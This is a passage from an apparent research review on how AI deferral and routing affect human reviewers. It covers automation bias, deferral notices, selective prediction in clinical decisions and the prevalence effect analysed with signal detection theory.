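The large drops combine two effects. Right suggestions probably raised the figures in the first column, and wrong ones lowered those in the second. Without the radiologists' unaided answers, we can't tell how much of the gap is harm from wrong suggestions. In a separate study from Milan, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, readers followed deliberately wrong AI advice in about a third of cases.

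Training might also protect people. To test this, Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft for a few seconds and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

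In the easier rounds with AI advice, members of the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of trials and cadets in 3.9%. These percentages appear to include trials in which this error was impossible because the advice was right. In a separate analysis of only the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 18.2% and 8.3%, after adjustment for practice scores, knowledge of AI and a few other traits. Susceptibility may be higher still, because participants whose first answer was already wrong could not switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

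The cadets were clearly less likely than the public to adopt a wrong answer, but it is hard to attribute this to their training. The cadets had scored 77% in the practice rounds and the public 52%, where guessing would give about 50%. Many members of the public were probably guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores should correct for some of this, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The public also took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar.

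Cadets switched their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when it was described as still being tested (4.6%). The public's rates were nearly identical, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group.

### When reviewers resist a right verdict

Under-reliance means giving an automated output less weight than the evidence warrants. Kahn and colleagues report that participants in both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make under-reliance far more common than automation bias. The figure is hard to interpret because the advice was correct in only about half the trials, so 45% of all trials would mean that participants rejected correct advice about nine times out of ten. More likely, the count includes participants who already had the right answer and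 had no reason to switch. The researchers note that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

Radiology provides better evidence. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays. They saw some X-rays alone, some with the AI's estimated probability of each disease, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. In part of the experiment, they judged the same patients with and without the AI, usually at least two weeks apart. Most of these diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined judgment of five highly experienced specialists.

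The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't make them more accurate on average, even though they moved their own probabilities towards those predictions. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was very confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. They also made unsure radiologists more accurate and confident ones less accurate. Seeing the clinical history did improve average accuracy, which suggests that radiologists have useful information that the AI lacks.

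Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with two mistakes. Radiologists give the AI too little weight, and they treat its prediction as independent of what they have seen for themselves. A simplified version of the reasoning uses odds. Let $L$ be how many times more likely the AI's output is when the patient has the disease than when the patient doesn't. Then

$$\text{odds after seeing the AI} = \text{odds before} \times L^{\,b}$$

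Here $b$ is the weight the radiologist gives the AI. If the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's, the correct value is 1. A lower value is under-reliance and a higher one is automation bias.

Suppose a radiologist thinks that disease and no disease are equally likely, and the AI's output is four times as likely with the disease as without it. The correct odds of disease are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A radiologist who gives the AI half its proper weight ($b = 0.5$) arrives at 2 to 1, or 67%, which is too cautious but better than ignoring the AI.

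Suppose the radiologist and the AI are reacting to the same shadow, as in the previous section. Given everything she has seen, the AI's output might be only 1.5 times as likely with the disease as without it, so the correct probability is 60%. If she treats the output as independent evidence and gives it full weight, she ends up at 80%. Even at half weight, she reaches 67%, still too high. A reviewer can therefore underweight an AI in general and still rely on it too much in a particular case.

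According to Agarwal and colleagues, seeing the AI's prediction would always help radiologists if their only mistake were giving it too little weight. It can do harm because they also fail to allow for the evidence they share with the AI. When a confident radiologist sees an uncertain prediction, she may treat it as an independent second opinion and become less certain, although the AI has only looked at the same image and knows less about the patient. A router based on the AI's confidence sends people these uncertain cases. In the researchers' calculations, most cases were best left to the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction.

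This is compatible with the findings from pathology. The pathologists seem to have given their AI nearly half the weight in the final estimate, even though it made substantial errors on about half the images. The radiologists' AI was better than most of them, so they should have given it more weight.

Reviewers may also respond to an AI label rather than to the advice itself. *Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026) describes an experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos in which education experts graded student work after seeing recommended grades. The recommendations were identical, but some experts believed they came from an AI and others from a human grader. When a recommendation seemed too harsh, experts raised the grade more if they thought it came from an AI. Parker reports that the resulting gap in grading was 22% larger under the AI label. This figure is relative, so if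 the gap was small to begin with, the label changed the grades only slightly.

The experiment, as Parker describes it, shows that the label mattered, but we cannot tell whether the experts relied on the AI too little without knowing which grades were right. If the recommended grades really were too harsh, the experts who changed them more did the better job.

### How often the AI is right in the queue

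Whether it helps or hurts to follow an AI depends on the cases. Suppose reviewers adopt the AI's answer in a share $s$ of their disagreements with it, regardless of who is right. They gain where the AI is right and they were wrong, and lose where it is the other way round. The cases that both get right or both get wrong cancel out, which leaves

$$\text{change in reviewers' accuracy} = s \times (\text{AI's accuracy} - \text{reviewers' own accuracy})$$

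Both accuracies are for the same cases, and the reviewers' accuracy is their accuracy when they don't see the AI's answers. The table applies this to the invented example from the previous section, assuming reviewers adopt the AI's answer in a third of disagreements.

| Cases | AI's accuracy | Reviewers' own accuracy | Effect of following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 that the AI keeps | 98.0% | 97.2% | +0.3 points |
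| 1,000 routed to people | 60.0% | 75.0% | −5.0 points |
| All 10,000 | 94.2% | 95.0% | −0.3 points |

If these reviewers saw the AI's verdicts on a random sample of all cases, their tendency to follow them would do almost no harm. In the queue, the same tendency lowers their accuracy by five points, to the 70% in the example. The AI's advice would have helped slightly on the 9,000 cases that reviewers never see.

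Reviewers can still benefit from a weak AI if they are good at telling when it is right. Suppose the reviewer and the AI are both wrong on 150 of the routed cases. That leaves 250 cases where only the reviewer is right and 100 where only the AI is. Reviewers would then have to be more than 2.5 times as likely to follow right advice as wrong advice for the AI's answers to improve their accuracy.

Better routing doesn't remove the problem. The ideal rule from the first section sends people only those cases where they are at least as likely as the AI to be right. Reviewers who follow the AI indiscriminately on those cases cannot raise their accuracy and may lower it. A router that uses only the AI's confidence can instead send people cases where the AI is more likely to be right. In the melanoma example, the model is more accurate than the doctor even when its confidence is low, so the doctor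 should usually follow its answer, and under-reliance is the more harmful mistake.

Reviewers rarely know which kind of queue they have. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding by Lyell and Coiera that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. Reviewers may therefore trust an AI too much on hard cases if it has been accurate on easy ones. A reviewer who has seen only the overall scores in the example, 94.2% for the AI and 95.0% for people, might reasonably treat the two as equally accurate and defer to the AI in half of their disagreements. In this queue, that would lower accuracy by seven and a half percentage points.

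## What changes when reviewers are told that the AI has passed a case to them?

Telling reviewers that the AI has passed a case to them made people more accurate in one experiment and made no difference in another. In a third, clinicians who saw this notice left more illnesses untreated. Much of the difference between these results seems to come from what else the reviewers saw on the screen. Forecasts based on old human labels assume that the notice is harmless, which the third result calls into question.

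### Four messages about a photograph

Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 participants online in Britain and the United States to find out what the camera-trap system should tell people. Each participant practised on ten pictures with help from the AI, which was right about nine. They then judged 80 more pictures, 20 with each of four messages, and the researchers varied which pictures came with which message.

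All 80 pictures came from the router's queue, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. A participant who saw a prediction without a deferral notice could reasonably have assumed that the AI was confident. The researchers also chose equal numbers of the AI's correct detections, correct rejections, misses and false alarms, so the AI was right on half of the pictures, far less often than in the practice round.

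| Message shown with the picture | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56.5% |
| The AI deferred, plus its prediction | about 59% |

The paper gives the first two figures, and the other two can be calculated from its averages. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so these pictures were very hard for people as well as for the AI. The labellers in the original forecast were right 96.1% of the time, but they were different people judging a much easier mix of pictures.

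The deferral notice alone raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points compared with no message. That is a useful gain for one line of text, but it affects only the pictures that people see. The researchers estimate that the system would send people about 1,000 of roughly 100,000 pictures in a typical month, so the notice would add about 35 correct answers.

Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants took the notice as a sign that a picture was difficult and concentrated harder. They didn't record how long people spent on each picture, so this is a guess. If it is right, part of the gain may come from contrast, because each participant saw some pictures with the notice and some without, and may have put less effort into those without it. In a real queue every picture would carry the notice, and people might soon stop paying attention to it.

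### Why wrong predictions did more harm than right ones did good

Showing people the AI's prediction without telling them it had deferred the case raised accuracy by 5.1 points on the pictures the AI got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. Bondi and colleagues have a simpler explanation for this difference than the apparent one, that people found the wrong predictions more convincing.

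People and the AI tended to fail on the same pictures. When participants weren't shown the AI's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the pictures it got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. Showing a correct prediction could therefore fix only about a third of answers, while showing a wrong one could turn about half from right to wrong.

The numbers fit this explanation well. On the pictures the AI got right, 33.7% of answers were wrong without the prediction. Showing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points, so it corrected about 15% of those wrong answers. On the pictures the AI got wrong, showing the prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, so about 17% of the right answers became wrong. Participants therefore followed good and bad predictions at nearly the same rate. They also followed the AI more when they were unsure, as seeing the prediction increased agreement with the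 AI by 11.6 points when they had low confidence in their answers and by 4.5 points when they had high confidence.

### How accurate must the AI be before its prediction helps?

The AI's accuracy of 50% was a result of how the researchers picked the pictures, so their finding that predictions hurt overall may not hold for a real queue. The paper doesn't calculate a break-even point, but its figures are enough to estimate one. Let $q$ be the share of the queue on which the AI's prediction is right. Then

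$$\text{change in accuracy} = 5.1\,q - 8.7\,(1 - q)$$

in percentage points, which is positive only if

$$q > \frac{8.7}{5.1 + 8.7} = \frac{8.7}{13.8} \approx 63\%$$

When the AI's prediction is right 50% of the time, as in the experiment, showing it to reviewers lowers accuracy by 1.8 points. In a test set of about 150,000 pictures, the router deferred 1,297, and the AI's prediction was right on 57.7% of those. At that rate, showing it would still lower accuracy by about 0.7 points.

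This estimate assumes that the gain from a right prediction and the loss from a wrong one stay the same whatever the mix of pictures. That may change over time, because reviewers who worked with the system for months might notice how often it was wrong on deferred pictures and follow it less. The estimate also assumes that the 80 pictures are typical of the queue apart from the AI's accuracy. The sizes of the gain and loss are uncertain too. If the true gain were 6 points and the true loss 8, the break-even point would be 57%, and showing the prediction would make almost no difference on the real queue.

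The 63% figure also shouldn't be used for other reviewers. According to the formula in the previous section, people who follow an AI equally often whether it is right or wrong benefit only if it is more accurate than they are. These participants would be right on about 60% of a queue with this mix, which is why their break-even point is close to 60%. For reviewers who get 75% of their queue right on their own, the break-even point would be around 75%. A designer could also show the prediction on some routed cases and hide it on others, depending on how likely it is to be right.

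The calculation compares the prediction alone with no message, and it probably doesn't apply when reviewers also see the deferral notice. With the notice, adding the prediction lowered overall accuracy from 61.9% to about 59%. But participants were right on about half of the pictures the AI got wrong under every message except the prediction alone. So the notice seems to have protected them from wrong predictions, and most of the loss must have come from pictures the AI got right. Perhaps participants who saw both messages took the deferral as a reason to doubt the prediction. The paper doesn't report the breakdown needed to check this, though its statistical tests show that the effect of the prediction depended strongly on both the notice and whether the AI was right.

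Bondi and colleagues don't expect the same pattern in other datasets or with other kinds of reviewers. They gave the survey to two experts who work with the Serengeti pictures. The notice improved both experts' accuracy, but the effects of the messages combined somewhat differently.

### A notice that made no difference

In the camera-trap experiment, people may have tried harder because the notice warned them of a difficult picture. They have less reason to do so with a learning-to-defer router, because it sends them cases they are good at. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested such a router on 1,200 photographs of everyday things, such as aeroplanes, bears and boats, that noise had made hard to recognise. They trained it partly on labels from earlier human workers.

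The 196 participants each sorted 20 pictures into 16 categories. One group knew that the AI had passed the pictures to them, and they also saw five others, interspersed among the 20, that the AI had labelled itself. A second group judged pictures that the AI had passed on but heard nothing about an AI. A third group judged pictures drawn at random from the whole test set.

| Who judged the pictures | Pictures | Accuracy |
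|---|---|---|
| People who knew about the routing | Queue | 84.5% |
| People who did not know | Queue | 83.7% |
| People working alone | Random sample | 67.1% |
| AI | Queue | 60% |
| AI | Whole test set | 75.8% |

Including a group that didn't know about the routing separates the effect of selection from that of changed behaviour. Selection accounts for 16.6 points of the 17.4-point difference between the random sample and the informed group. Knowing about the routing accounts for at most 0.8 points, which could easily be due to chance.

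The usual forecast would have been too low here. Combined accuracy was 80.0%, which implies that the router sent people about 17% of the pictures. A designer who assumed that people would be as accurate on those pictures as on the random sample, where they scored 67.1%, would have forecast a combined accuracy of about 77%.

Hemmer and colleagues expected delegation to help by raising people's self-efficacy, their belief in their own ability to do a task. People who judged queue pictures rated their self-efficacy afterwards at about 5.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.6 for those who judged random pictures. The researchers conclude that this confidence explains part of the gain in accuracy. But they measured it after the task, when people who had recognised most of their pictures had good reason to feel capable. The group that didn't know about the AI felt just as confident as the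 informed group, so the confidence can't have come from knowing that the AI had passed them the pictures.

This result also fits the idea that contrast helped in the camera-trap experiment. Hemmer and colleagues' informed group knew that the AI had routed them every picture they had to label, so the notice didn't single out any picture for extra care.

### Withholding one answer out of several

In both experiments, the AI either answered a single question about each photograph or left it to a person. In medicine, an AI often makes several predictions about the same patient, and it can show some and withhold others. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, studied this with 259 clinicians from nine American states, nearly all in hospital medicine. About three quarters were physicians, and most of the rest were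 physician assistants or nurse practitioners.

The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply the blood with enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways) are common causes, and a patient can have any combination of them or none. For each patient, the clinicians rated how likely each condition was and decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. At least four physicians had independently reviewed each patient's records, and their assessments served as the right answers.

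Each clinician judged nine of the 45 patient cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, an AI scored each condition from 0 to 100, where 50 or more meant the condition was likely. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some scores.

The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. They hid every wrong prediction and a few right ones, because no real router would be perfect. In all, they hid 28 of the 135 predictions, and about 11% of those 28 were right. A router in a hospital couldn't work this way, because the diagnosis wouldn't be known yet. But the method lets the researchers study how clinicians react to a missing prediction without also testing how well a router finds the AI's mistakes.

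The table covers only the conditions with these 28 predictions. It shows misses as a share of the conditions that patients had, and false alarms as a share of the conditions they didn't have.

| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld, with notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment misses | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treatment false alarms | 40% | 55% | 41% |
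| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnostic misses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diagnostic false alarms | 28% | 44% | 21% |

When clinicians saw the wrong predictions, they gave more unnecessary treatments and missed more necessary ones, as one would expect from automation bias. Withholding the predictions removed the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra misses. Clinicians seem to have left pneumonia untreated about as often when the AI's wrongly low score was hidden as when they could see it. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the worse mistake for these patients, since delaying antibiotics can be dangerous.

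The evidence for more misses is weaker than the treatment figures alone suggest. The researchers chose diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome before collecting data, and withholding the predictions returned clinicians' diagnostic accuracy almost to its starting level. Diagnostic misses rose from 39% to 46%, but the paper doesn't mark this difference as statistically significant. Treatment misses did increase significantly, but treatment accuracy showed no significant drop, falling from 62% to 55%.

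Another weakness is that the cases without AI always came first. If clinicians became more likely to leave conditions untreated as the survey went on, misses would have risen in both AI groups. On the 107 predictions that everyone could see, misses fell slightly in the later cases, which counts against such a drift. But the AI was mostly right on those predictions, which may have hidden the drift.

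The researchers report in an appendix that the survey software also mistakenly showed some clinicians the same patient twice, first without the AI and later with it. They kept the repeated cases because leaving them out didn't change the findings. They excluded 13 people who had completed the survey unusually fast at an odd hour and didn't reply when asked to confirm their medical training.

Withholding predictions still looks worthwhile for the task as a whole. On the 107 predictions that everyone in the AI groups saw, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% for clinicians who saw every score and 83% for those who had some scores withheld. Weighting by the number of predictions gives overall accuracies of about 73%, 75% and 77%, respectively. These overall figures are rough and assume a router that catches every wrong prediction. A real router would miss some wrong predictions and withhold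 more of the correct ones.

### Experience with AI

The extra misses came mainly from clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in their practice. Among these 181, treatment misses rose from 30% without AI to 43% with predictions withheld. Among the 78 who had used such a tool, misses rose only from 35% to 37%, and accuracy stayed at 61%. Experienced users may have learned that a missing prediction has no particular meaning.

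That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. Jabbour and colleagues had too few participants to test differences between subgroups. The experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians. Being a physician doesn't seem to have protected them, though, since misses rose by 11 points among all physicians and by 10 points among physician assistants and nurse practitioners.

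### When reviewers take a missing prediction as a "no"

Clinicians may have read "the model defers to you" as a sign that the AI had found nothing. To prevent this, the researchers required clinicians, before they saw any deferrals, to select an answer saying that the AI might or might not have predicted the condition and that they should make their own assessment. But someone can choose the right answer on a form and still react differently when a score is missing.

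If clinicians took a missing prediction as a "no", they should have missed more conditions and raised fewer false alarms. In diagnosis, misses rose by seven points and false alarms fell by seven, which fits this well. The treatment figures fit less well, because misses rose by 11 points but false alarms didn't fall. Clinicians may simply have found the later decisions harder, and they did rate cases as slightly more difficult when the AI deferred.

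Jabbour and colleagues also suggest availability bias, the tendency to judge something as more likely when it comes to mind easily. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia has heart failure in mind, which already explains the patient's shortness of breath. The clinician may then fail to consider pneumonia, even if they understand what the missing score means.

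A missing prediction isn't always neutral, however. It can be real evidence, depending on when the AI withholds its answers:

$$\text{odds after deferral} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{deferral} \mid \text{disease})}{P(\text{deferral} \mid \text{no disease})}$$

An AI's deferral is evidence about whether a patient has the disease, unless the AI defers equally often on patients with and without it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and the AI defers on 30% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. It then defers on 30 patients with pneumonia and 90 without, so 25% of the deferred patients have pneumonia, compared with 10% of all patients. A reviewer who took deferral as a sign that a patient doesn't have pneumonia would lower their estimate when they should raise it.

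An AI that easily recognises healthy patients and struggles with the rest would produce a pattern like this. In that case, telling reviewers to ignore the deferral would be safer than letting them read it as a "no", but it would still discard useful information.

### Why the two notices had different effects

In the camera-trap task, participants who read that the AI had deferred had no other prediction and still had to say whether there was an animal, so the notice was hard to mistake for an answer. In the hospital task, the notice appeared next to scores for other conditions, and the clinician could move on by treating only the conditions the AI had scored as likely. This difference between the tasks seems to be the best explanation for the different results, though nobody has tested it by giving the same people both kinds of task.

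The reviewers differed too. The lay participants judged unfamiliar pictures for a flat fee and may have been able to try harder, so a hint that a picture was difficult could make them look more carefully. Clinicians deciding on a patient's treatment were probably trying hard already. But the notice also helped both Serengeti experts, so expertise alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

The two experiments also used different comparisons. Bondi and colleagues compared the notice with no message in a survey where everyone had already practised with the AI. Jabbour and colleagues compared it with cases that clinicians had judged before they heard of the AI. They had no group for whom the AI withheld predictions without saying so, so their results can't show whether the notice caused the extra misses or the missing score would have caused them anyway. A notice may be better than an unexplained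 missing prediction in both settings, and both may be worse than having no AI in the hospital setting.

Bondi and colleagues also report their results as accuracy, without separate figures for misses and false alarms. The gain of 3.5 points shows that participants made fewer mistakes overall, but it doesn't rule out a change in the kind of mistake. Half of the pictures contained an animal, so a shift towards answering "no animal" could have increased misses and reduced false alarms with little effect on accuracy.

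### How deferral affects the advice that reviewers do get

An AI's deferrals may also change how people treat the advice it does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked 455 people to make eight personal finance decisions with advice from an AI. One group received advice every time. The other group knew that the AI would advise only when it judged its input useful, and twice saw the message "No advice available". The researchers chose those two occasions at random, so the missing advice carried no information about the decision. They measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where both groups received advice.

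Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 38% accepted the later advice if the AI had always advised them before, compared with 53% if it had sometimes withheld advice. Among the rest, acceptance was 73% if the AI had always advised and 68% if it had sometimes withheld advice, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect depended on how skilled people thought they were, not on how well they did.

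The self-rated experts who received constant advice seem to have grown tired of it. When their first answer was wrong, they accepted the AI's advice 57% of the time early on and 41% later, although the advice was always good. Self-rated experts who had a break from the advice showed no such decline. They also reported less mental effort, but in the researchers' analysis this accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points. Another possible cause is that the constant adviser sometimes recommended switching from one good option to an equally good one, which may have annoyed people who were sure of their choice. The researchers found no sign of this, but they had only 115 self-rated experts across both groups.

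Reviewers who see only deferred cases without predictions get no advice to accept or reject, so this effect wouldn't arise for them. It could matter for clinicians who see only some of an AI's predictions. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians with some predictions withheld were two points more accurate on the cases where they did see a prediction than clinicians who saw every prediction. They may have been more willing to follow the AI's scores, which were mostly correct, but the researchers didn't test the difference, and it could easily be chance.

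## How does the mix of cases in the queue change the reviewer's judgment?

The router can influence a reviewer who sees none of the AI's output, because it determines how often positive cases appear in the queue. People judge the same image differently depending on how common positives are. In most experiments, they miss more positives when positives are rare (the prevalence effect). But in a 2026 experiment with a simulated deferral queue, participants made more mistakes on whichever class was common.

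### How routing changes prevalence

The odds formula in the previous section implies that positives become more common in the queue if the router sends people a larger share of the positives than of the negatives, and less common if it sends them a smaller share.

In an invented stream of 10,000 cases, 500 are positive. One router clears the easy negatives. Another automatically decides the obvious positives and negatives and sends reviewers its low-confidence alerts, most of which are false alarms.

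| | All cases | Queue after clearing easy negatives | Queue of doubtful alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 500 | 475 | 50 |
| Negatives | 9,500 | 1,900 | 1,950 |
| Prevalence | 5% | 20% | 2.5% |

Pesenti and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a queue of doubtful alerts. An airport screener who receives mostly bags with pointed but harmless objects gets used to dismissing them quickly, and then dismisses a dangerous one.

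A queue can consist mostly of false alarms and still contain a higher share of positives than the original stream. In the Yichang data, about 98% of the AI's flags were unconfirmed, but confirmed tuberculosis was almost six times as common among the flagged X-rays as among all the X-rays.

Routers that select uncertain cases also tend to send people a disproportionate share of the rarer class, probably because the AI was trained on few examples of it and has low confidence in those cases. Pesenti and colleagues tested three deferral methods. One used only the AI's confidence, one compared it with an estimate of the human's, and one trained the AI and the router together. About 3% of the chest X-rays used for training showed a collapsed lung. When the routers sent people 10% of the test images, those images included 38% to 48% of the collapsed lungs. If the test images had the same mix as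 the training images, collapsed lungs would make up about 12% to 16% of the queue.

The researchers then removed training examples of one class from three other datasets. For galaxy images, that class grew from about half of the queue to about 90% with two of the methods, and from 46% to 67% with the third. For tweets sorted by whether they contained hate speech, it reached about 90% of the queue with all three methods.

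A class can fill 90% of a queue that holds a tenth of all cases only if it makes up at least 9% of incoming cases. A queue this lopsided therefore requires a class that is scarce in the training data but fairly common in use, as might happen when a hospital buys an AI trained on a different population. Collapsed lungs are rare in both, so they would make up only about a third of the queue even if the router sent every one of them to people.

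### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory describes how someone decides whether an uncertain case is positive. It treats the reviewer's impression of a case as a number, the strength of the evidence. An obvious tumour produces a high number and clearly healthy tissue a low one, but some healthy tissue looks suspicious and some tumours look harmless. The standard version assumes that the numbers for positive and negative cases each follow a bell curve, with equal widths but different averages.

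The separation, written $d'$ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages in standard deviations. It measures how well the reviewer can tell positives from negatives. The criterion is the level of evidence above which the reviewer answers "positive". Raising it reduces false alarms and increases misses but doesn't change $d'$.

The best criterion depends on prevalence. Let $x$ be the evidence from a case, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. The equation for the bell curve implies that this evidence is $e^{d'x}$ times as likely to come from a positive as from a negative. If $p$ is the prevalence, then

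$$\text{odds that the case is positive} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times e^{d'x}$$

A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should answer "positive" whenever these odds are above 1. Solving for $x$ gives the criterion $k$:

$$k = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)}{d'}$$

Suppose $d' = 2$. At 50% prevalence, the logarithm is zero and the criterion lies at the midpoint. At 10% prevalence, the logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so the criterion rises to 1.1. The average positive has evidence of 1.0, so slightly more than half of all positives now fall below the criterion.

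| Best possible reviewer with $d' = 2$ | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion, measured from the midpoint | 0 | 1.1 |
| Share of positives missed | 16% | 54% |
| Share of negatives judged positive | 16% | 2% |
| Mistakes per 1,000 cases | 159 | 70 |

The reviewer can still tell positives from negatives exactly as well as before, although missing more than three times as many positives would make them look careless or less skilled. Their shift in criterion minimises mistakes at the new prevalence. Keeping the criterion at the midpoint would have caused 159 mistakes per 1,000 cases at 10% prevalence, 143 of them false alarms.

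Minimising mistakes makes sense only if a miss is exactly as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is $r$ times as bad, the best criterion is lower:

$$k = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right) - \ln r}{d'}$$

With $d' = 2$ and 10% prevalence, a reviewer who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should keep the criterion at the midpoint, and will miss 16% of positives. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, North American breast screening probably finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women. At that prevalence and the same $d'$, a reader who considered a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall equally bad would miss about 97% of cancers. The midpoint would be the right criterion only if a missed cancer were nearly 300 times as bad as an unnecessary recall.

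If reviewers in the invented stream read all 10,000 cases with a sensitivity of $d' = 2$ and gave misses and false alarms equal weight, they would miss 68% of the positives. They would miss 38% of the positives in the queue without easy negatives and 80% of those in the queue of doubtful alerts. Clearing the easy negatives therefore raises the number of positives found from 159 to 295, even though the router wrongly clears 25 positives.

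This estimate of the gain is probably too high, because the negatives left in the queue are the ones that look most like positives. If $d'$ fell to 1.5 in the queue, reviewers would find about 205 positives. Routing changes both the difficulty of the cases and the prevalence of positives, and here the two changes have opposite effects on how many positives reviewers find.

### The prevalence effect

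People usually shift their criterion toward the theoretical optimum. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants searched displays for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings for radiologists, airport security officers and drivers watching for hazards.

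*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared people's judgments when targets made up 40% to 60% of the items with their judgments when targets made up 30% or less, most often 2% to 5%. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items showed no reliable change. Professionals' willingness to report a target fell about as much as novices'.

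The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported larger effects than big ones, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their requirements.

A reviewer searching an image must decide whether a spot is suspicious enough to report and when to stop looking for others. The simple theory leaves out the second decision. Rare targets affect both. After ten normal X-rays in a row, a radiologist may demand stronger evidence before reporting a spot and may also stop searching sooner. Stopping early is a reasonable response if further searching rarely finds anything, though it can look like carelessness.

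The criterion in these calculations is inferred from error rates, which would be the same whether rarity made the reviewer demand stronger evidence or made every case look slightly less suspicious. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that attributes the prevalence effect to biases in both how people evaluate information and how they respond to it.

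Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily reduce missed cases. Epping and colleagues analysed an experiment in which students classified white blood cells as cancerous or not. The researchers told the students the mix of cancerous and non-cancerous cells before each block of images and gave them no feedback during the main task. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. The miss rate rose when the researchers used the majority verdict of seven students on each image.

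Majority voting improves accuracy only when individuals are more often right than wrong. If three reviewers each miss 30% of positives independently, their majority vote misses about 22%. If each misses 54%, as the ideal reviewer does at 10% prevalence, the majority vote misses 56%. A platform that collects several opinions on every routed case could miss more rare positives than one that uses a single reviewer, unless it reports a case as positive even when fewer than half of the reviewers vote positive.

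### Mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

Laboratory volunteers might take rare targets less seriously than doctors do. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether the effect also occurs in real screening. Over nine months, they secretly added 100 mammograms with fictitious names, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They added them so slowly that cancer prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the radiologists reported noticing. Nine months later, six of the same radiologists each read all 100 in a session of about three hours.

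In normal work, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. In the laboratory session, where half of the exams showed cancer, they missed 12% of the same cancers. False alarms were somewhat more common in the laboratory, at 27% compared with 20%, though that difference could be due to chance. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work were found by all six laboratory readers, so those tumours were clearly visible to people who expected to see cancer often.

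The laboratory and the clinic differed in more than prevalence. Radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and that their answers affected no patient. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, which would have made misses rarer there. They couldn't test both prevalences in the same setting, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their real patients seemed to have cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would need thousands of normal exams.

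The error rates themselves suggest that more than the criterion changed. Signal detection theory recovers the separation from them with

$$d' = z(1 - \text{miss rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the matching point on a bell curve. This gives a $d'$ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. If only the criterion had moved, the drop in misses from 30% to 12% would have raised false alarms to about 42%, well above the 27% that occurred. The radiologists may have searched more thoroughly in the laboratory. But only one radiologist read each exam in the clinic, so the apparent difference in $d'$ could also be chance.

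The criterion moved by only about 0.4 on these figures. For an ideal reader, a change from 1% to 50% prevalence would move it by roughly 3, regardless of how serious a miss is relative to a false alarm, as long as that stayed the same. The radiologists' shift was therefore far smaller than the theoretical optimum, but it still more than doubled the miss rate.

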